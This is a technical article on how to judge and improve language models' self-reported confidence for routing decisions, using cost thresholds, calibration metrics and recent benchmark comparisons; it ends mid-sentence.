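# Calibrating a language model's self-reported confidence: prompt instructions, category rules and agreement across repeated calls

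## What a confidence field is for and how to judge one

A confidence field is the part of a language model's output where the model states how likely its answer is to be correct. Software built on language models often needs a basis for deciding, for each item, whether to act on the answer, pass the item to a stronger, more expensive model, or send it to a person. Engineers call this decision routing and the move to a stronger model or a person escalation. The simplest method is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 1 with each answer and escalate whenever the number falls below a fixed threshold.

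The arrangement depends on the model's reported confidence being accurate, and it is often too high. Developers have tried to fix this with prompt instructions on how to report confidence, and with rules that route every item in a category the same way, whatever its reported confidence. Some drop the number and check whether several cheap calls give the same answer. Judging these remedies requires knowing what the number is supposed to do, which is easier to see in an example with prices.

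For example, a support desk might receive 1,000 customer messages a day. A language model gives each message a label, such as refund, delivery or cancellation, and a confidence. Software then acts on the label by issuing the refund or cancelling the order. The cost of a correct automatic action is negligible, but a wrong one costs $40, including money paid out and time spent undoing it. The desk can instead pay $4 to have a person read the message. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the reviewer is always right.

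Reviewing every message costs $4,000 a day. If the desk automates everything and the model is right on 80% of messages, the 200 errors cost $40 each, or $8,000 in total. If the desk could review exactly the 200 messages the model gets wrong, it would pay only $800. The confidence field is meant to help the desk choose which messages to review, so that the daily cost falls from $4,000 towards $800.

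### Where the number can come from

A confidence signal can come from three sources, one of which is token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each step it computes a probability for every token it might write next. If the model gave the label "refund" a probability of 0.97, the desk can use 0.97 as its confidence in that label. Programming interfaces return these probabilities as logarithms, so they are usually called "logprobs".

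Stated confidence is the number the model writes in the field. It needs no special access or extra calls, but it is generated text like the rest of the output. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested such numbers in 15 models, cautions that a stated probability may partly reflect the prompt's framing or plain instruction-following rather than the model's underlying uncertainty.

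The remaining source is agreement across calls. The desk sends the same message several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and takes the share of calls that return the most common label. This also requires no access to the model's internals, but every extra call costs money.

Which of these a desk can use depends on its supplier, and access to token probabilities has been shrinking. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, a request can ask for log probabilities only if it sets the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept that setting, so they give no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do accept it, so they can still give token probabilities with reasoning off, but access may be unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users who tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with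 reasoning off got the probability of the chosen token, but often got a server error when they requested the probabilities of several alternatives. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got an empty list whenever the request also forced the output into a fixed JSON format, which a desk with a label field and a confidence field would probably want.

Anthropic offers a layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software library, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both log-probability parameters as "Ignored". Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log probabilities for the Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Later, a developer posted *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* with the platform's error message, "Logprobs is not supported for this model". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked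 on Google's forum whether this was a bug and was told that it was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. A forum reply is weak evidence of policy, but it fits the error message. For many of the strongest commercial models, then, a desk has to work with stated confidence, agreement across repeated calls, or both.

### From two prices to a threshold

Suppose for now that the desk knows the true probability p that a given label is right. Acting on the label costs $40 with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × $40. Review costs $4 for certain. Acting is the better choice when

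(1 − p) × 40 ≤ 4, that is, when p ≥ 1 − 4/40 = 0.9.

In general, the desk should act only if p is at least 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost). *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that, when a language model can hand work to a human, only this threshold minimises expected cost, provided the model's estimate of its own accuracy matches the true probability (perfect calibration).

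C. Chow worked out this rule in 1970 for pattern recognisers that may decline to classify an item. The recogniser rejects the item when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) puts such decisions into a general form, using a table with a row for each possible action, a column for each possible truth and a cost in each cell. The best action is the one with the lowest expected cost. In the desk's table, acting costs $0 if the label is right and $40 if it is wrong, and review costs $4 either way.

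It is easy to forget that a review costs the same whether or not the model's label was right. A manager might enter $0 for reviewing a mislabelled message, reasoning that the review caught an error and so paid for itself. But the $40 it avoided is already counted in the other row, and the reviewer's wages are the same. Elkan finds this kind of mistake in a well-known set of loan data, where the cost of denying a loan depended on whether the applicant would have repaid, although the bank's cash flow was the same in both cases. On the desk, the mistake would move the threshold from 0.90 to about 0.91 (40/44), which is harmless, but it would matter more if reviews were more expensive.

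Only the ratio of the costs matters in the formula, so a desk with a $1 review and a $10 error has the same threshold of 0.9. Errors with different costs should have different thresholds. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. On the support desk, a wrongly issued refund of $400 needs a threshold of 0.99, while a wrong canned reply that costs $5 to fix needs only 0.2. If an error costs less than a review, the desk should never review.

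All of this takes p as known. A confidence field supplies an estimate of p, and the estimate may be off. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work through the case in which it is off by the same amount everywhere. Let the model overstate every probability by 0.05. The desk still cuts at 0.90, but it now acts on every message whose true probability is 0.85 or more. A message with a true probability of 0.87 goes through at an expected cost of $5.20 when a review would have cost $4. With a bias of 0.05 in the other direction, the desk pays $4 to review a message with a true probability of 0.93, which it could have automated for an expected $2.80. They prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. (The loss falls only on messages whose true probability lies between the intended cut and the shifted one, so a desk with no messages in that band would lose nothing.)

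If a confidence field is biased by the same amount everywhere, moving the threshold by that amount corrects for it. The errors in real confidence fields are usually less uniform.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers marked 0.80 are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. People confuse the two, but a score can have either one without the other.

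Desk A has a model that writes 0.80 on every message, and 80% of its labels are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence field is useless for routing, because the value is the same for the 200 mislabeled messages as for the rest. Since 0.80 is below 0.90, the best policy is to review every message, for $4,000. A desk that had no confidence field but knew its model's overall accuracy would do the same.

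Desk B's model is also right on 800 of 1,000 messages, but it writes 0.99 on 600 of them and 0.95 on the other 400. It is right on 570 of the 600 (95%) and 230 of the 400 (57.5%). If the desk takes these numbers literally, it automates everything, because both are above 0.90, and pays $8,000, the worst possible result. If it sets the threshold at 0.97 instead, it automates the 600 and pays $1,200 for 30 errors and $1,600 to review the other 400, for a total of $2,800. A desk that knows where to set the threshold therefore spends $1,200 a day less with the badly calibrated field than with the perfectly calibrated one.

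Research on this subject commonly uses three measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by each group's share of answers. Desk A has an ECE of 0. Desk B has an ECE of 0.6 × |0.99 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.95 − 0.575| = 0.024 + 0.150 = 0.174.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who use ten groups of equal width, note that ECE depends on how one draws the groups. Suppose a model writes 0.99 on 500 messages and is right on 90% of them, and writes 0.91 on another 500 and is right on all of them. With ten groups, both values fall in the top one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is 0 even though the model is more confident on the set where it is less accurate. With twenty groups, the two values fall in separate groups, each with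 a gap of 0.09 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.09.

The signed gap, average stated confidence minus accuracy, is a cruder measure. It shows whether a model tends towards overconfidence or underconfidence, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found this with GPT-5-mini. The accuracy implied by its escalation choices averaged 80%, against a true 78%, but in individual conditions the implied figure ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

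The Brier score needs no groups. For each answer, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, square the result, and average over all answers. Lower is better. It is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, meaning that honesty minimises the expected score. If the true probability is p and the model writes q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

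and the second term vanishes only when q = p.

The first term depends on how uncertain the answers are, so a Brier score means little without a baseline. On the four-option questions of *Confidence Bench*, someone who guesses at random and honestly reports 0.25 scores 0.1875. On the support desk, reporting the overall accuracy of 0.80 every time scores 0.16, the same as desk A. Desk B scores 0.183, which is worse than reporting that constant. Suppose B's operator checks a labelled sample and replaces 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.95 with 0.575. B's Brier score then drops to 0.126. Both desks are now perfectly calibrated, so the remaining difference between 0.16 and 0.126 is due entirely to discrimination. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, though a low score is often read as good calibration alone.

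AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. On desk A every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. On desk B there are 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 570 × 170 = 96,900 of them, the right answer has 0.99 and the wrong one 0.95. Another 56,200 pairs tie and count as 28,100. The AUROC is therefore (96,900 + 28,100) ÷ 160,000 ≈ 0.78.

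AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, not on their level. If desk B's model wrote 0.6 and 0.2 instead of 0.99 and 0.95, the AUROC would still be 0.78, but a desk that took the numbers literally would send everything to review.

| | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 on all 1,000 | 0.99 on 600, 0.95 on 400 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.174 |
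| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.183 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Daily cost, numbers taken literally (cut at 0.90) | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Daily cost at the best cut | $4,000 | $2,800 |

A buyer who judged the desks by ECE or the Brier score would pick desk A. That is the right choice for someone who will apply the 0.90 threshold without testing it, but the wrong one for someone who has a few hundred checked answers for choosing a threshold. A desk with poor calibration but good ranking can fix the problem by relabelling its numbers or moving the threshold. Elkan likewise recommended finding the threshold empirically for naive Bayes classifiers, simple statistical models that usually rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 and 1. Neither change helps desk A, because neither can separate answers that have the same confidence value.

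### When the next stage is another model

So far we have assumed that an escalated message goes to a person who is always right. Many systems escalate to a stronger model first. Such a system is called a cascade, a sequence of models that starts with the cheapest and passes an item on only if the current model seems unreliable. The theory changes because the stronger model also makes mistakes.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule for two fixed models. Write p₁ for the probability that the cheap model is right on a given item and p₂ for the probability that the strong one is. Let c be the cost of calling the strong model, measured in units of one error. Keeping the cheap answer costs 1 − p₁ in expectation, and escalating costs 1 − p₂ + c. So the rule is to escalate exactly when

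p₂ − p₁ > c.

If a call to the strong model costs the desk $0.40, or 0.01 of a $40 error, the desk should escalate a message whenever the strong model's chance of getting it right is more than one percentage point higher than the first model's. Chow's rule is the special case in which the second stage is always right. If the $4 reviewer is always right, then p₂ = 1 and c = 0.1, and the condition is p₁ < 0.9, as before. If the reviewer is right only 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.85.

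The best rule depends on both models, while a confidence threshold depends only on the cheap one. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the threshold loses nothing if ranking items by p₁ gives the same order as ranking them by p₁ − p₂, which means the strong model adds most on the items that are hardest for the cheap model. This holds when the strong model is equally reliable on everything. It also holds if the strong model halves the cheap model's error rate on every message, for example, because the gain from escalating still grows as p₁ falls.

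Routing by confidence can fail badly when the strong model is a specialist. Suppose the desk has 100 refund messages, on which the cheap model is right 80% of the time, and 100 warranty disputes, on which it is right 60% of the time. The strong model is right on 98% of the refund messages but only 55% of the warranty disputes, and the desk has the budget for 100 escalations. A confidence threshold escalates the warranty disputes because they have the lower confidence. Even if the cheap model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, this raises total errors from 60 with no escalation to 65. Escalating the refund messages instead would cut them to 42.

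Jitkrittum and colleagues describe two more ways a confidence threshold can fail. The first is noisy labels, which leave some items with no predictable right answer. Both models are at chance on these items, but the cheap model's confidence is low, so the threshold sends them to the strong model anyway. On a support desk, these would be messages too vague for any label to be more than a guess. The second is a shift between the training data and the data the models are used on. The cheap model's probabilities may then no longer be reliable, and the shift may affect one model's accuracy more than the other's.

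They tested all three on image classifiers. For the specialist case, the smaller model covered every class in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the larger model had trained on all the dog pictures plus a varying fraction of the rest. When that fraction was 100%, comparing both models' confidence gave little advantage over a threshold on the smaller model's confidence. At 4% and 2%, the larger model was a dog specialist, and the comparison did clearly better because it escalated only dog pictures.

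Comparing both models' confidence, though, means calling both on every item, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. So Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the strong model's advantage from the cheap model's output alone. They trained one version on a held-out sample in which each item counts +1 if only the strong model was right, −1 if only the cheap one was, and 0 otherwise. The learned rules beat the plain threshold in all three settings, but the threshold was about as good where the strong model was a generalist and the data were clean. If the strong model's errors follow no pattern visible in the cheap model's output, the learned rule reduces to a threshold. In one specialist test the network overfitted its training sample, even though it had only two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units.

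The formula for the best rule applies unchanged to language models, since it involves only the chances that each model is right. The experimental results are less certain to apply, because the small network read token-style probabilities for a whole fixed list of classes, while a confidence field gives the desk one number. But the desk also has the label, and a separate threshold for each label would be enough to handle the refunds and the warranty disputes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, part of an older line of work on Chow's rule, proposes a similar remedy for a different problem. It shows that a single threshold stops being optimal once the probability estimates contain errors, and it reports advantages from using thresholds tied to the individual classes when classifying remote-sensing images.

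## How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

In 2022, two groups found that language models can estimate whether their own answers are right. Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned a model to write a probability next to its answer, and the probabilities correlated well with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. Xiong and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence as a number, as a confidence field does, and found that the numbers were high and clustered together. In their review of this early work, ffrench-Constant and colleagues add that calibration tended to improve in more capable models.

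Models are far more capable now, but measurements from 2026 differ on how well calibrated they are. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy in one test but was about 16 points too high in another.

### Confidence Bench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues built their benchmark from 200 four-option questions, which they keep private so that the questions don't end up in training data. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds. In a spatial question, a marble goes into a mug with a hole in the bottom, someone turns the mug upside down onto a table, and the model has to say where the marble is. The maths questions take several exact steps. The word-lookup questions ask, for instance, for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. The unknowable questions ask about things like the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day,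 which nobody could know without having seen it.

The prompt asked for an answer and a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 100, where 100 meant certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. One volunteer also answered the questions, with internet access and one minute for each.

| | Right | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
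|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
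| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

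The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows roughly the score each model would get if, like desk A, it wrote the same number every time.

Five models scored worse than the honest random guesser's 0.1875. This comparison is harsh because a guess with a 25% chance of being right has a less uncertain outcome than an answer with a 67% chance. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, but its 0.191 is better than the 0.220 it would get by writing 67 on every question, so its stated confidence is somewhat informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than a constant confidence would, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse.

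The top two models had the same Brier score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right more often, while Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence improved its score more. The volunteer's stated confidence improved their score more than either model's did.

Calibration also varied with the kind of question. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the maths questions. On the unknowable questions, they tended to state a confidence of 25% but picked the right option much more often than that, so they were underconfident. Flash-Lite was also slightly underconfident on those, but badly overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds.

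An average over a mixture of questions that includes both arithmetic problems and unanswerable questions partly reflects how well a model tells the two apart. That ability would be less useful for a support desk whose messages are all similar.

The clustering that Xiong and colleagues noticed persists in some models. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence scores were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100, and they had little relation to its accuracy. The cluster at 25 may come partly from the prompt, which gave 25 as the number to write when guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its answers were right more often when its stated confidence was higher.

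Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score. Raising GPT-5's reasoning from low to standard helped, but the difference between standard and high was within run-to-run variation. Newer models were not always better, since the Gemini 2.5 models beat the more recent Flash-Lite.

GPT-5 Nano's score of 0.133 reflects more than the confidence it stated, because the benchmark counts a reply without a usable answer as a random guess at 25%. Such replies made up 18.7% of Nano's total, and many were refusals to quote copyrighted text.

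### The same model on different tasks

The most favourable results come from a test of whether models can spot AI-generated portraits. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models 198 portraits, a third of them real photographs, and asked for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 on each. Of the 14 models they tested in June 2026, 11 were overconfident. The worst was Llama 4 Maverick, whose stated confidence averaged 87.5 while its accuracy was 58.3%.

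A follow-up test four weeks later covered five new releases. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 0.1 points above its accuracy, and the other four models ranged from 5.7 points below to 3.3 points above. Discrimination between right and wrong answers also improved. For most of the June models, average confidence on right answers was within two points of average confidence on wrong ones. The two averages differed by 8.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.4 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

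GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score of 0.073 reflects its accuracy more than the quality of its stated confidence. If it had given its overall accuracy as its confidence for every portrait, it would have scored about 0.07 or 0.08, depending on how one weights the real and AI portraits.

For Claude Fable 5, the verdict was a better guide to accuracy than any average. The model identified all 132 AI portraits but also called 15 of the 66 real photographs AI, so its "real" verdicts were always right. A desk could use this by setting a separate threshold for each label.

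Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, got much worse results from models working as agents, which search files with software tools before they answer. Sánchez asked each model 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents. Each question required two to five linked look-ups, and each model answered it three times with only the relevant files and three times with the whole collection.

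When given only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 82.9% of the time. It gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90, with an average of 98.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version was one of the two best models on Confidence Bench, was right 85.2% of the time, and its average confidence was 99.9.

When searching the whole collection, GPT-5.6 Sol made about 18 tool calls per question instead of 6. Its accuracy fell to 78.9%, but its average confidence fell by less than a point. Whether the model had used up its search budget was a better warning of error than its stated confidence. It was right 44% of the time when the budget ran out and it had to answer, compared with 88% when it answered freely. The software running an agent can detect when the budget has run out without asking the model.

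Overconfident scores can still help in choosing which answers to review, as the results from desk B show. With the whole collection, Qwen3.8-Max was right on only 74% of its answers, but it was right on 71 of the 76 it marked 90 or above and on 20 of the 47 it marked lower. At the support desk's prices of $40 per error and $4 per review, reviewing only the answers marked below 90 would cost $388, while reviewing all 123 would cost $492. The same cutoff would cost $900 with GPT-5.6 Sol, because 22 of the 118 answers it marked 90 or above were wrong.

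The overconfidence in this experiment is probably smaller than it looks. Sánchez found that the scoring program had marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting only such equivalents changed 46 of about 1,470 answers from wrong to right. In the original scoring, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. A provisional rescoring lowers that to about 50%, which would still leave a desk with many confident errors.

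In another test, confidence was sometimes higher on the wrong answers. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short exam answers to their writers, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Contrary to expectation, the youngest writer is the most formal. DeepSeek V4 matched 23% correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, and stated 88% confidence on average.

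Stated confidence had no detectable relation to correctness for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, it tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Anyone who reviewed Grok 4.5's least confident answers would be checking the ones more likely to be right. The experiment used only three texts, chosen because they mislead, so it doesn't show how common this pattern is.

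GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 took part in all three of these studies, and also in a short chart-reading quiz that Sánchez ran.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | GPT-5.6 Sol: stated | Claude Fable 5: right | Claude Fable 5: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI portraits | 92.8% | 92.9% | 88.6% | 82.9% |
| Reading charts | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Questions on documents, relevant files only | 82.9% | 98.5% | 89.4% | 91.8% |
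| Matching texts to writers | 63% | 64% | 94% | 67% |

A model's calibration depends on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol stated nearly the same confidence on charts and documents, but its accuracy differed, so it looks well calibrated on charts and badly calibrated on documents. On the exam texts, its average confidence again matched its accuracy, but its confidence didn't distinguish right matches from wrong ones, which makes it a real example of desk A. Claude Fable 5 was least confident on the exam texts, where it was right 94% of the time. A desk can't tell from these rows how either model would do on customer messages.

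### Where overconfidence comes from

One explanation is the training that turns a base model, which is trained to predict text, into an assistant that follows instructions and holds a conversation. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used multiple-choice exam questions to compare six open-weight models before and after this training. They ran the finished models both with and without the chat format, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's.

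When confidence was measured from token probabilities, the second stage of training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised ECE by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027 to ECE. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, ECE averaged over the six models was 0.39 for the base models, 0.55 after the second stage and 0.61 with the chat format. These three figures are high partly because the models had to rate all four options of each question, three of which are wrong.

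The second stage usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model scores replies and training pushes the language model towards replies that score well. If the reward model gives a higher score to an answer marked "95% sure" than to the same answer marked "60% sure", whether or not the answer is right, the language model learns to write "95% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found this kind of bias in reward models.

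Lee cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that models that learned by imitating example replies tended towards calibrated confidence, while models that learned by maximising a reward became overconfident. The comparison of base and finished models fits this account but can't confirm it, because it measures the effect of the whole second stage at once.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models trust an answer more because it is their own. They placed the same answer either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's, and then asked how likely it was to be correct. When they asked for a percentage, the six models gave on average 18 points more to the answer in their own turn. GPT-5.2 gave 11 points more. The researchers suggest that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence for the answer. (Moving the answer to the user's turn therefore also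 works as a remedy.)

This bias explains only part of the excess. Exactly one of the four options per question is right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers were in the model's turn, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the answers were in the user's turn, it still ranged from about 135% to 243%.

Such totals make sense if the stated confidence depends more on the question than on the answer. A model that finds a question easy would then give a high number to whichever option it has to rate. Kim and Kang (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* with five small open models. They filled in an answer where the model's own would normally go and let the model write only the probability. Stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, which were mistakes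 another model had made on the same questions. It also tended to be higher for wrong answers that the model itself had given earlier. Position can't explain this tendency, because every answer appeared in the same place in the conversation. The model may find its own mistakes more plausible.

Models may also learn default values in training and fall back on them. Xiong and colleagues, as reported by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, suggest that models imitate how people express certainty. People rarely say they are 83% sure, so a model that has learned from their writing might favour a few familiar, high numbers.

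The evidence for defaults is mostly the clustering. On the exam texts, DeepSeek V4's stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 5 points around an average of 88. Lee concludes that a stated confidence is a better clue to which model wrote it than to whether the answer is right. If GPT-5.6 Sol has defaults, they must depend on the kind of task, because it averaged 98 on the documents and 64 on the exam texts. None of these experiments traces a default to the training data, so this explanation has less support than the other two.

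The explanations are compatible. Reward training could raise a model's stated confidence in general, while the lack of attention to the particular answer would explain why that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones so poorly.

### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

The confidence for a given label should stay the same if an engineer rewords the desk's prompt without changing its meaning, but it should usually change if the model switches its label from "refund" to "delivery". Calibration and AUROC don't test either property directly. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose three measures that do, none of which needs the right answer.

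Robustness measures how stable the stated confidence is when the prompt is reworded. The researchers reword the prompt several times, keep the versions that give an answer with the same meaning, and take the standard deviation of the confidence. Robustness is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations over all questions. If three versions of the desk's prompt produce the label "refund" with confidences of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the robustness on that message is 0.86.

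Stability uses the same calculation, but with one prompt and several sampled answers that mean the same thing. Sensitivity measures how far apart the confidences are between answers with the most common meaning and answers with the rarest, relative to the spread within the most common group. If the model writes 0.90 every time it answers "refund" and 0.50 when it answers "delivery", the sensitivity is 0.40. If it writes 0.90 for both, the sensitivity is 0.

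Xia and colleagues applied these measures to ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, in 11 language models. Most of the methods were robust and stable but did poorly at distinguishing answers with different meanings. This makes their robustness less impressive, since a model that states 0.90 confidence for every answer would be perfectly robust and stable.

A simulation shows that the usual measures, ECE and AUROC, can look very good even when a confidence estimator ignores the answer it is rating. Each simulated question has its own probability of being answered correctly, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and receives ten answers. One estimator knows each question's probability but never looks at the answer. Its ECE is 0.01 and its AUROC is 0.83, but its sensitivity to the answer is 0.

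That estimator would still be useful to a support desk because it would send difficult messages to a person. But it would miss careless mistakes on easy messages, and it couldn't help choose between two labels for the same message. A desk that plans to ask for several candidate labels and keep the one with the highest stated confidence needs a confidence field with high sensitivity, whatever its AUROC.

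Rewording can be risky even when average robustness is high. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence changed when they wrote the same correct answer in a different accepted form. A small change matters when the confidence is close to the threshold. If a new prompt lowers the confidence on a message from 0.92 to 0.88, the desk sends the message to a person, although neither the message nor the label has changed.

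### Comparisons with token probabilities

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence is better than token probabilities. Kim and Kang cite Tian and colleagues (2023), who found stated confidence better calibrated, and Ni and colleagues (2024), whose results favoured token probabilities on less common questions. Kim and Kang suspect that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure token probabilities.

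The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang asked each of five models for a short guess and the probability that it was correct, on four sets of questions. They then kept the answer and the stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability in different contexts. These included the original prompt, where the model had produced the answer, and the question alone, with no instruction to keep the answer short.

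| Average over the 20 combinations of model and question set | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence appears to rank answers much better than token probabilities with the bare question, but much worse with the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the method with the better AUROC changed, by a margin larger than sampling error could explain, and the same was true of ECE.

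The average ECE of the token probabilities hardly differs between the two contexts because the errors happened to be about the same size, though mostly in opposite directions. After the bare question, the average token probability was 0.149, usually well below the model's accuracy. After the original prompt, it was 0.732, which was too high in every combination.

Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess, probably because models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable whether or not it is right. Asking for a confidence number made only a small further difference. The change also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to small ones.

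If a desk can still get token probabilities, it makes sense to take them from the same call that produced the label. Token probabilities taken this way ranked answers somewhat better than the stated confidence did, at least in these open models. They still overstated accuracy, so the desk would have to choose its threshold from checked answers whichever measure it used.

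## Instructions on how to report confidence

A desk that depends on stated confidence can try to improve it by rewording the prompt, which requires no training and no access to the model's internals. Early results were promising. Tian and colleagues (2023) compared ways of getting confidence scores from models trained with human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on trivia questions, science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. The models' written confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). One prompt asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and another asked for a verbal phrase instead of a number.

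Those models are now old, and the main comparison was between stated confidence and token probabilities. It doesn't show how much a desk that already uses stated confidence could gain from better prompt wording.

### Lower numbers and better-ordered numbers

An instruction can lower every confidence score by about the same amount or lower some more than others. The difference matters at Desk B, where the model gave a score of 0.99 on 600 messages (and got 30 of them wrong) and 0.95 on the other 400.

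Suppose a new instruction lowers every number by 0.1, to 0.89 and 0.85. ECE improves from 0.174 to 0.146 and the Brier score from 0.183 to 0.159, but the AUROC stays at 0.78 because the order of the messages hasn't changed. With the threshold at 0.90, the desk now reviews everything and pays $4,000, which is less than $8,000 but more than the $2,800 it would pay with the old numbers and a threshold of 0.97. Lowering the numbers by 0.07 would also have achieved $2,800 with the threshold at 0.90, but the desk can't know that without checking answers, and once it has checked them it can move the threshold instead of changing the prompt.

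Now suppose the instruction makes the model consider other labels, and its confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.95 on 40 messages, 20 of which have the wrong label. The desk can automate 560 messages with 10 errors and review 440, for a total of $2,160. The AUROC rises to 0.82. The ECE hardly changes (0.172), so a desk that judged the two instructions by ECE would choose the wrong one.

### Defining the scale

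A plain request for a number from 0 to 100 doesn't explain what 70 means. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) used a scale from "completely unsure" to "absolutely certain", which defines only the ends, and only in words. Frequency wording gives every number a meaning:

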